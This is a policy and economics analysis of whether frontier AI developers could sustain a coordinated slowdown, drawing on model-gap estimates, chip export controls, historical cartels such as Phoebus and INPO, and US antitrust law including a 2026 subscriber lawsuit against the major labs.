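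The gap between open-weight and closed models may be wider in cybersecurity than overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that one of those two models, GLM-5.2, lagged less in cybersecurity than overall. It matched a closed model from February 2026 on cybersecurity and one from December 2025 overall.

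The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months when the test data were private and four to six months when they were public. Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or not.

A single measurement can also mislead because it depends on the date it was taken. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the figure grew to 93 only because 29 days passed. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the leaders' true advantage larger. Most of these measurements fit a lead of three to seven months, so the members could gain roughly that much delay if outsiders did not slow down.

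### When outsiders slow down too

Outsiders might not keep up their speed if the leaders slowed down, because they learn from the leaders' models. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Suppose that for every month of progress the members give up, outsiders lose a fraction *k* of a month. The total delay then rises from *G* to

*G*/(1 − *k*).

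With a six-month lead, the delay is eight months if *k* is 0.25, twelve if it is 0.5 and twenty-four if it is 0.75.

Nobody has measured *k*. The essay *America First* calls it very plausible that pacing American AI would also slow open models elsewhere. Recent evidence from China is mixed. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes more than two months without a major Chinese release after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. Some people took this gap as proof that Chinese models depended on copying. 佘 regards Moonshot's subsequent release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, despite the defences, as a counterexample. Neither inference is secure, since two months is a short gap between major models, and Moonshot could have collected any data it needed before the defences improved.

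An outsider can use distillation to catch up with the models it copies, but not to surpass them. If the members stopped releasing stronger models, outsiders that relied on distillation would therefore slow down as they caught up. Delaying releases could protect the members' lead even if their internal research continued at full speed.

Outsiders with less computing power might also progress more slowly even without agreeing to slow down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times China's computing power for AI. By this estimate, a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The American lab could then slow to 53 percent of its full speed without falling behind the Chinese lab.

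If Chinese developers had advanced at 53 percent of the leaders' speed, however, they would have fallen more than five months further behind in a year. The average gap between open and closed models was about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI put it at four months for January to May 2026. Copying, better methods or extra chips have probably made up for most of the difference so far. Computing power could matter more in future, as Parrack expects, because a company can use it to run AI researchers as well as experiments.

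### What keeps newcomers out

Training a frontier model costs more every year, but reaching any fixed level of capability gets cheaper. The American think tank CNAS projected that the cost of training a model to a given level would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $250 million in a year and $1 million in five years.

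A restraint agreement weakens one of the barriers to entry that protect it. Newcomers have to match the members' models, and when the members hold back, those models improve more slowly, so matching them costs less than it would in a race.

| Barrier | Why it keeps newcomers out | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Few firms can pay for a frontier training run | Falling training costs and free models to build on |
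| Chips | Very few firms can make the most advanced ones | Smuggling, rented computing power and better algorithms |
| Electricity | New power plants and grid connections can take years | Abundant power in some countries, including China |
| Talent | Few people have experience of frontier training | Staff who change employers, published research and leaks |

The need for capital can keep a start-up out of the market, but not a company like Amazon. Talent no longer seems to be much of a barrier for the best Chinese developers. *America First* describes their teams as extremely talented and only months behind, despite having less computing power.

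Open-weight models lower several barriers for newcomers, who can download one and pay only for further training. The original developer cannot take a model back if it proves dangerous. An agreement among the leading firms also cannot delay dangers that outsiders' models already pose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in one evaluation. According to Epoch AI, its successor, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

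Outsiders sometimes hold back too. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work.

### Chip supply as an outside barrier

A cartel can survive without natural barriers to entry if someone controls an input that every producer needs. For AI, that input could be advanced chips. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, has succeeded in making the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to produce leading chips. China's SMIC, which lacks these machines, gets fewer usable chips from each batch, and they perform worse. The Decoder cites a forecast that Huawei's output would provide 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

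Governments can slow developers outside the agreement by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking machines. Suppose the members have a lead of *G* months and slow to a fraction *s* of their former speed. If export controls cut an outsider to a fraction *v* of its former speed, the lead lasts *G*/(*v* − *s*) months, as long as *v* is greater than *s*. For members with a six-month lead who move at half speed, cutting the outsider to three-quarter speed makes the lead last 24 months instead of 12 and doubles the total delay to a year. Cutting the outsider to half speed preserves the lead indefinitely.

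Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. But export controls have been less effective than some expected. CNAS projected that by 2027, training on older chips that comply with the export rules could be roughly ten times as expensive. If costs fall fourfold a year, a tenfold increase would set a developer back about 20 months, far more than the gaps measured in 2026. According to The Decoder, Anthropic attributes China's progress to smuggled chips, computing power in foreign data centres and distillation.

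Chip controls also take time to work, because developers can keep using chips they already have. The controls become less useful as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs.

### Does slowing down help China?

Critics of pacing argue that it gives China an opening. According to Berkowitz, the investor and former Trump administration official David Sacks made this objection on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Leavy (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that China already leads in open-weight models and that the plan would discourage American ones. The Chinese model Qwen was downloaded three billion times in six months, which gives China influence over what developers elsewhere build on.

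The strength of the objection that outsiders could overtake the members depends on how long the slowdown lasts and which developer would be more careful. Amodei argues that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Suppose the chance of disaster is 5 percent if a member reaches a dangerous capability first and 30 percent if an outsider does, and the outsider has a 10 percent chance of being first. The overall risk is 7.5 percent. If slowing down cuts the members' risk to 2 percent, it lowers the overall risk only if the outsider's chance of being first stays below about 20 percent. A short slowdown could easily keep it below that level, while one that used up the members' whole lead probably would not. If outsiders were just as careful as the members, losing the lead would not raise the risk of an accident, though it could still shift military power.

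Parrack gives two reasons why pacing might do the United States little harm. First, racing also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Second, a lead is worth little if China can steal the models, and American companies could use the extra time to protect them. These arguments support a slowdown in which companies improve their security, but they do not show that a long one would be safe.

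Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that one country could have the best models while another has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. Extending the American lead to gain time for safety could also make conflict more likely, because Chinese leaders might act before a very large lead became permanent.

In a statement quoted by Akash on LessWrong, one developer says it would pause only if well-resourced labs in multiple countries stopped under the same conditions, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". This condition protects the developer from being overtaken, but it also lets a single outsider prevent the pause.

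### Keeping competitors out in the name of safety

Restrictions that stop outsiders from building dangerous models can also protect the members' sales. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who argues that Amodei wants to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models to protect Anthropic from cheaper open-source competitors. The Chinese Communist Party owns the newspaper and has its own reasons to oppose the restrictions. But the article also cites the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who thinks the plan would stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

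The suspicion is reasonable because the same rule can serve both purposes. According to Chhabra, Anthropic has refused since September 2025 to supply companies majority-owned by entities in restricted regions such as China. This makes distillation harder but also denies potential competitors a useful tool. Likewise, a ban on releasing dangerous weights could prevent attacks, but a ban on all open weights would mainly protect companies that charge for access.

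Exclusion can also make a wider agreement harder to reach. Amodei wants to seek coordination with China while maintaining export controls, and expects his measures, if well executed, to significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by People's Daily Online, calls this contradictory. The two aims are compatible if the controls give China a reason to negotiate, but much less so if China expects the controls to stay whatever it agrees to.

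Members could reduce both problems by letting any developer join on the same terms. Only developers that accepted the limits and inspections would get access to chips and shared safety research. This would give outsiders a reason to join when they would otherwise gain more by staying out while others hold back. The companies could not make this offer to Chinese developers on their own, because American export law restricts who can buy the chips.

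## Past agreements to hold back technology or raise safety

In detailed studies of individual cartels, new competitors have broken up more cartels than secret cheating has. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed large samples of cartels and detailed studies of 19 industries, which together had formed 50 cartels. In the detailed studies, new competitors were the main cause of just over a third of the collapses. Disagreements over the terms caused about a quarter, wars and legal action caused about another quarter, and cheating ended only three of the 50 cartels.

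Cheating looks more important in the large samples, where internal conflict accounts for between 24 and 59 percent of collapses. But those figures combine cheating with open disagreement. The two need different remedies, because better monitoring can catch a firm that secretly exceeds its quota but can't settle a dispute with one that openly demands a bigger quota.

### How long cartels last

The average cartel duration in the large samples ranges from 3.7 to 10 years. Many cartels collapse within a year, many last between five and ten years, and a few last for decades. Japanese export cartels, which were legal and had their government's active support, lasted longest on average.

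Some industries needed several attempts to form a lasting cartel. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before they formed a cartel in 1894 with better means of control. Another, formed in 1906 with a stronger trade association behind it, lasted fifty years. A study of 151 British industries found collusion most likely where demand grew moderately and less likely where it grew or shrank fast. This is discouraging for an agreement among AI firms, because demand for AI is growing fast.

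Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had punished since 1990. Half lasted seven years or more, and the average was 8.1 years.

| What ended the cartel | Number of cartels | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| An investigation that grew out of another case | 13 | 8.8 |
| A customer's complaint | 7 | 4.0 |
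| Other investigations, including those started by whistleblowers | 29 | 8.2 |
| A member's confession in return for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Growing competition from outsiders | 7 | 6.4 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Levenstein and Suslow count confessions as collapses from within, because a member confesses when it no longer finds the cartel worth keeping. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already implicated in a vitamin cartel, gave evidence about a methionine cartel that a large producer had refused to join and under which prices had barely moved, but it kept quiet about a methylglucamine cartel whose two members controlled the whole world market.

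The 81 cartels were active for a combined 654 years, and 30 of them collapsed from within, a rate of about 4.6 percent a year. At that rate, nearly four in five would survive for five years if no authority intervened.

Estimates based on discovered cartels probably overstate how long cartels last, because cartels that last longer are more likely to be caught. Suppose half of all cartels would last one year and half would last ten, and the authorities have a 10 percent chance of discovering an active cartel in any year. They would discover 10 percent of the short-lived cartels and 65 percent of the long-lived ones, so 87 percent of the cartels they discovered would be long-lived. They would rarely discover attempts that failed at the first meeting.

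A restraint agreement might need to last only a year or two, and just over nine-tenths of the convicted cartels lasted more than two years. But for AI companies, the bigger uncertainty is how many attempts fail before they leave a record, which cannot be estimated from any sample of convicted cartels.

### What the durable cartels did differently

Levenstein and Suslow also estimated how a cartel's organisation affected its yearly risk of collapsing from within. The risk was 86 percent lower for cartels that had agreed in advance how to compensate members whose sales fell short of their share. The vitamin A cartel, like the lysine cartel, required members that had sold too much to buy from the others. The risk was 78 percent lower where a trade association helped run the cartel, but the authorities were also about two and a half times as likely to break up these cartels.

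Cartels that had punished a member for cheating were about four times as likely to collapse. The punishment may not have caused the collapse, because a cartel already in trouble has more reason to punish. But the finding fits a general pattern in which durable cartels tried to prevent disputes. About 80 percent exchanged information to monitor one another, all met in person, and many tolerated a little cheating. These estimates rest on only about 30 collapses, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

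The number of members had no clear effect on the risk of collapse, but the risk was more than three times as high if at least one member earned too little to cover its interest payments. Market interest rates made no difference in this sample. However, Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, which examined more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, found that cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high. The findings on members' finances and on real interest rates both fit the theory that impatient firms are more likely to break cartel agreements.

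Outsiders could overwhelm a cartel quickly. Chinese producers' share of the world vitamin B6 market rose from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, and the cartel's members abandoned it the next year.

### Carmakers and smog

Most of these cartels fixed prices or divided markets. Agreements to hold back a technology are rarer, and the best-known American example never went to trial. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. According to vLex's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the government accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls and in buying other inventors' patents on those controls. The government said the conspiracy began in 1953 and lasted 16 years. Time's *Autos* reported that the government also named seven smaller manufacturers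 as co-conspirators, and that it had itself encouraged the companies to work together on pollution.

A central part of the arrangement was a 1955 agreement to share patents on pollution controls. A company that invented a better device had to let its rivals use it, so each had less reason to do research, even in secret. A company also could not have hidden installing a device early, because anybody could buy its cars.

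Carmakers had little to gain from breaking such an agreement in any case. A driver who pays extra for a cleaner car still breathes everyone else's exhaust, so a carmaker that moved first would have won few customers. If a lone defector in the restraint example gained only 1 instead of 6, *D* would be 11 and the critical discount factor would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. Restraint would be much harder for AI companies, because they would have to hold back the thing their customers pay for.

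Outsiders put the carmakers under pressure well before the lawsuit. The companies had told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from independent suppliers, which made controls compulsory on the 1966 models, and the carmakers met that deadline with their own systems. The suppliers were able to break the restraint without building cars, by showing a regulator that the technology worked.

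The case ended in October 1969 with a settlement in which the companies admitted nothing and paid no fine. The settlement barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1982). Nobody established how much the companies' agreement had slowed the technology. The plaintiffs in a later private case, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Hall Approved), conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay.

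### Carmakers and diesel exhaust

The evidence is better for a similar agreement among German carmakers forty years later, because the companies admitted it. Their diesel cars removed nitrogen oxides from the exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. A car that uses more fluid can remove more of the pollution, but the driver has to refill the tank sooner. According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), from June 2009 to October 2014 Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated their tank sizes and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also exchanged information on how much fluid they expected their cars to use.

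Tank size and range together limit how much of its emissions a car can clean. If the companies agree on a 16-litre tank that must last 16,000 kilometres, each car can use at most one litre per 1,000 kilometres on average, even if its system could clean better with two. The companies still had to meet the legal standard, but they no longer had to worry that a rival would exceed it. EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (2021) quotes the EU's competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, saying that all of them had the technology to exceed the standard.

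The companies could easily check each other's compliance. Their engineers met regularly, in groups that Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* calls the "circles of five", after the five brands involved. Any company could also measure the tank in a rival's new car.

Nobody outside the group seems to have broken up the agreement. The Commission dates its end to October 2014, but according to Ashurst, inspectors did not arrive until 2017. Stricter European emission limits for new models took effect in September 2014, which may have left the companies less room to hold back. Daimler later revealed the agreement and escaped a fine, while Volkswagen and BMW paid a total of €875 million. Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) notes that there was no sign the companies had coordinated the illegal software some carmakers used to cheat on emission tests.

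The Commission's competition department did not object to much of the carmakers' other joint work, including a standard opening for refilling the tank, jointly developed software for dosing the fluid, and minimum quality requirements for some parts. It accepted the quality requirements partly because each company remained free to demand more. A ceiling on cleaning, by contrast, stops a company from doing better than its rivals. Limits on AI capabilities are also ceilings, although their purpose is to reduce a danger rather than to avoid the cost of reducing one.

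### The thousand-hour light bulb

The Phoebus cartel had the most elaborate enforcement of the three. The world's largest light bulb makers, including Osram of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands, formed it in Geneva in December 1924, and General Electric took part through foreign subsidiaries. They divided up markets, set sales quotas and agreed that an ordinary household bulb should last 1,000 hours, although many then lasted 1,500 or more.

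*The Great Lightbulb Conspiracy* (Krajewski, 2014) reports that members had to send samples of their bulbs to a central laboratory in Switzerland and paid fines if the bulbs lasted much more or much less than 1,000 hours. Even with these tests and fines, the average life of the bulbs took years to approach the target, falling from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 in 1933–34. Some members evaded the limit by designing bulbs for a slightly higher voltage than customers would use, which made the bulbs last longer.

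The 1,000-hour limit may not have hurt customers. A hotter filament gives more light for the same electricity but burns out sooner, so a bulb that lasts longer can cost more to run. In 1951 a British government commission accepted 1,000 hours as a reasonable compromise and rejected the charge that the cartel had chosen it to sell more bulbs. The fines suggest that at least some members would have made longer-lasting bulbs if the others had let them.

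Cheap bulbs from small Japanese workshops and a Scandinavian cooperative took sales from the cartel in the 1930s, but it was the Second World War that ended it. The cartel lasted about 15 years, although its members had meant it to continue until 1955. Stable demand probably helped it last. Levenstein and Suslow cite a British government study from the 1940s that lists electric lamps among the industries with steady cartel activity over long periods.

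### Responsible Care

Firms have also agreed to do more for safety than they would alone. Members have the same temptation to cheat, because each saves money by neglecting safety while benefiting from the group's good reputation.

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's American trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and emergency planning. Members had to commit to the codes, but in the early years they reported their own progress. No outsider checked their reports, and the association did not expel members that fell short.

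In *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used US government records of toxic emissions to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. Companies whose plants were dirtier than others in the same sector were more likely to belong. After the program began, members improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that such programs are hard to keep effective without explicit penalties, since a company can gain the reputation of membership without meeting its commitments.

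The comparison would miss any benefit that reached the whole industry, for example if non-members copied the codes. Results also depend on the kind of safety problem. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that membership greatly reduced accidents at chemical plants. A company suffers much of the damage from an explosion at its own plant, but its neighbours suffer most of the damage from its routine pollution. If that explains the difference in results, a voluntary AI scheme would do more to prevent failures that embarrass the developer than dangers that fall mainly on others. The association later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

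### The nuclear operators

American nuclear operators were in a similar position in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Regulators temporarily shut other companies' reactors of the same design, and the whole industry faced public hostility. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year. Rees (1994) called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because one company's accident could put all the others out of business.

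INPO sends teams to each plant, usually about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other operators, who know what a well-run plant looks like. INPO grades each plant and keeps the grades from the public, but the chief executives learn how their plants compare. Keeping the grades private encourages frank reports, and the comparison puts pressure on the companies with the lowest grades.

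Companies also faced penalties from outside the group. The industry's insurer took INPO's assessments into account when setting premiums, and the federal regulator could shut a plant down. It did so at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, after operators had been found asleep in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without success. After the shutdown, INPO's president wrote a damning letter to the company's board, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked at Peach Bottom only after the regulator had acted.

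Emergency shutdowns became much rarer at American reactors during the 1980s and 1990s, and the reactors spent far more time generating power. These improvements cannot all be credited to INPO, because the regulator also tightened its rules in those years. INPO's scheme also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large cavity that acid had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed it.

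Nuclear operators had two advantages that AI companies lack. Most of them were regional monopolies when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so they could share what they learned without helping a competitor. A well-run reactor also breaks down less often and earns more, so much of the safety work paid for itself. The American commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, but recognised that oil companies compete with one another and guard their technology. AI companies compete and guard their technology at least as much as oil companies do.

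### Which features went with lasting agreements

| Agreement | Members | How others could check | Penalties | Outsiders | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American pollution controls | Four large carmakers and, allegedly, seven smaller ones | Shared patents, devices visible on new cars | None known | Parts suppliers proved the technology worked | 16 years, by the government's account |
| German diesel cleaning | Three groups with five brands | Technical meetings, tanks measurable in new cars | None known | Other carmakers, with no known effect | 5 years |
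| Light bulbs | Most of the largest makers | Laboratory tests | Fines | Japanese and Scandinavian makers took sales | About 15 years |
| Responsible Care, early years | Well over a hundred companies | Members' own reports | None of any weight | Many chemical companies | Still in operation |
| INPO | All American nuclear operators | Inspections by peers | Premiums, peer pressure, the regulator | None in the country | Still in operation |

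The three agreements that held technology back all limited something rivals could examine in a finished product. The two between carmakers apparently needed no formal penalties, probably because the companies saved money by holding back and had few customers to gain by cheating. The light-bulb makers had more to gain by cheating, since a longer-lasting bulb is easy to advertise, and they needed a laboratory and fines.

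Duration is a poor measure of success for the two safety schemes. Responsible Care has outlived all three technology agreements, although its members' emissions fell no faster than other companies' in its early years. Members have little reason to leave a scheme that requires little of them. INPO required more, and it had inspectors with access to the plants and a regulator that could act when operators ignored them.

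The number of members matters less than cartel theory predicts. INPO had dozens of members, and the diesel agreement had three. Whether an agreement covers all the relevant firms seems to matter more. No American operator could run a reactor outside INPO for long, whereas the American carmakers could not stop independent suppliers from developing exhaust controls.

A restraint agreement among AI companies would combine the harder features of these cases. Members would give up something their customers want, as the light-bulb makers did, but much of what they had to limit would not be visible in the product. Evaluators inside the companies could provide the kind of access INPO's teams have, but they would not provide an insurer or a regulator like those that support INPO.

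Five cases cannot show which of these features is essential. Five features, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and several of them occur together in these cases. INPO differed from Responsible Care in its penalties, inspections, coverage and lack of competition among members, so any of these could explain its better record. The choice of cases is also biased, because lawsuits and confessions exposed the three technology agreements, while silent agreements that worked and proposals that failed are mostly unknown.

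The cases still show that competitors can sometimes hold back a technology for a long time. But the carmakers and light-bulb makers held back improvements in established products, and none of them believed that a rival with a few months' lead could win the whole market permanently.

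## How antitrust law changes what can be agreed and enforced

The light-bulb makers could run a test laboratory and collect fines because cartels were legal in much of Europe in the 1920s. AI companies that set up a similar system today could face lawsuits in the United States and fines in the European Union. The law affects an agreement's stability because it can make the agreement expensive to keep or to break.

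### What a ban does to stability

Members of an illegal agreement cannot sue a member that cheats, because courts will not enforce a promise to break the law. They cannot openly hire inspectors, and they have to trust each other not to confess. Under the US Justice Department's leniency policy, the first company to report a cartel and cooperate can escape criminal prosecution, while the others face fines and their managers can go to prison. The company that confesses can also owe much less in private lawsuits. A company that plans to cheat therefore has a reason to confess at the same time.

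Suppose that in the restraint example, legal risk lowers each member's payoff by an average of 2 per period while it takes part. *C* falls from 10 to 8. A company that cheats without confessing still bears the risk in that period, so *D* falls from 16 to 14. If it confesses and escapes every penalty, *D* stays at 16. A lawful contract instead makes cheating less attractive, because a company that cheats can expect to pay damages, here 4.

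| Legal position | *C* | *D* | *P* | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law neither punishes nor enforces the agreement | 10 | 16 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Illegal, no leniency | 8 | 14 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Illegal, full leniency for a member that confesses | 8 | 16 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Lawful contract, expected damages of 4 | 10 | 12 | 6 | 0.33 |

Leniency matters less for an agreement that its members announce publicly, because they have little left to confess. It would still give each member a reason to report a secret side deal, such as one on prices. Such reports would help the public if a safety agreement began to turn into a profit cartel.

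American courts enforce a fixed sum for breach of contract only if it is a reasonable estimate of the other party's loss, and reject one meant as a punishment. Much of the harm from a dangerous race would fall on people outside the contract, so the damages a court would allow could be too small to deter cheating. Companies could instead ask a court to order an end to the breach, or agree in advance on an arbitrator who could rule within weeks.

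### Output limits and the safety defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition, but they condemn a few kinds under the per se rule without hearing any justification. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court put limits on output under the per se rule, "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

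A joint pause takes the form of an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) concludes that a court that saw such an agreement as a limit on output would hold it illegal per se.

The *NCAA* case also shows how companies might avoid that result. The Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because sports leagues cannot exist unless rival teams agree on some rules, though it still struck the limits down. That exception fits AI companies badly because they can sell models without agreeing on anything. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, takes another exception from the case that might fit them better. Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with.

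Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so a defendant could not argue that competition was the danger. The engineers' argument is very close to the argument for a restraint agreement.

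AI companies could reply that a catastrophe would harm people who never bought their products. But the engineers' appeal to public safety also covered people who weren't customers, since those who die when a bridge collapses have rarely hired its engineer. A better distinction may be how much the agreement restricts. The engineers banned bidding on every project, however simple, whereas an AI agreement could apply only to models that had failed a safety test. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards pauses that are triggered by an evaluation and monitored, but that a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation.

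The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. A promise of lenient enforcement from one administration therefore gives companies limited protection.

### Slowing down without an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a case about cigarette prices, the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court held that plaintiffs need more than parallel behaviour to bring a conspiracy case. One AI company can therefore slow down, watch its rivals do the same, and speed up again if they speed up.

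Antitrust law makes a slowdown agreement difficult to start because the FTC can challenge a proposal even if nobody accepts it. A company that says it will slow down if its rivals do may be explaining its own policy or proposing a deal. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a call with stock analysts to invite its only rival to end a price war, and Valassis settled.

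Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work also prove an agreement. Companies need to commit themselves, notify each other, verify compliance and penalize defection, and each of these steps would help a plaintiff show that they had agreed and on what terms. So the law pushes companies towards vague, unmonitored understandings, which are the least stable kind.

Companies can avoid part of this problem by acting separately. Each could publish its own limits, hire an evaluator for its own reasons and let the evaluator publish the results. Rivals would learn what they needed to know without promising anything. But unlike the sugar refiners, they could not meet to settle disputes about what the limits meant. If an evaluator carried assurances from one company to another, a court might find a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors agree through a go-between.

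### Four versions of a coordinated pause

*Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes the most detailed scheme for a pause. As Felstead summarises it, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and publishes no related research. Other developers learn of the failure and also pause work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger, add safeguards, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

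Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to put this into practice. The legal ratings here are based on Felstead, and the stability ratings are based on the incentives discussed so far.

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Stability | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with the other developers | High if courts enforce it, otherwise moderate | High |
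| Mutual auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that all of them use | Moderate | Moderate to high |
| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | High where the law applies | None for complying |

Voluntary pausing has already failed a rough test. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in AI training. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow.

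The restraint example shows why coordination matters. Suppose one of two equal companies discovers that its model is dangerous. It gets 0 if it pauses alone and 6 if it hides the result and both keep racing, so it hides the result. If reporting the result would make both companies pause, it gets 10 by reporting. But the other company would then be tempted to keep racing, which would give it 16. The rule that most needs enforcing is therefore the duty to pause when another company's model fails a test. This duty also carries the most legal risk, because one company's test result reduces another company's output.

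With a mutual auditor, no developer signs anything with a competitor. Felstead finds this version more defensible, especially if the auditor is independent and its tests leave no room for discretion, but thinks the linked commitments may still work like a joint limit on output. The arrangement is also harder to enforce. A developer that broke its commitment would be breaching its contract with the auditor, which might lose little and so have little to claim. The contracts could let rival developers sue, but would then look much more like an agreement between competitors.

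A legal requirement to slow down removes the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. It also adds a regulator, which the nuclear operators' own safety scheme needed at the Peach Bottom plant.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, the four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. The subscribers date most of the coordination to 12 September, when the heads of the other three companies publicly backed Amodei's proposal. They argue that rivals harm consumers by agreeing to progress more slowly "than competition would otherwise produce".

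According to Stan, the complaint cites public statements by Amodei, who said that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman, who said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs can present Amodei's remark as a sign that the companies knew of the legal problem and Altman's as a decision to go ahead anyway. But Altman was writing about giving the public confidence in AI safety, and he also welcomed federal safety requirements. A company can work on AI safety on its own without a waiver, so his remark does not show that OpenAI had promised its rivals anything.

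The plaintiffs have some support in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), where the Supreme Court held that film distributors could conspire by each accepting an invitation they knew the others had also received. They may have more trouble showing that the four companies made a commitment and did not merely endorse an idea. To recover damages, they would also have to show that subscribers got less for their money, which is difficult while companies keep releasing new models, as Google did that autumn.

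The possible damages are large enough to affect behaviour even if the case is weak. If 20 million subscribers each lost $5 a month for six months, their losses would total $600 million, which the court would triple to $1.8 billion. Each defendant can be liable for the whole amount. If the case went ahead, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages about the slowdown, which gives the companies a reason to write less down and share less with evaluators. The court does not appear to have ruled on the claims by early December 2026.

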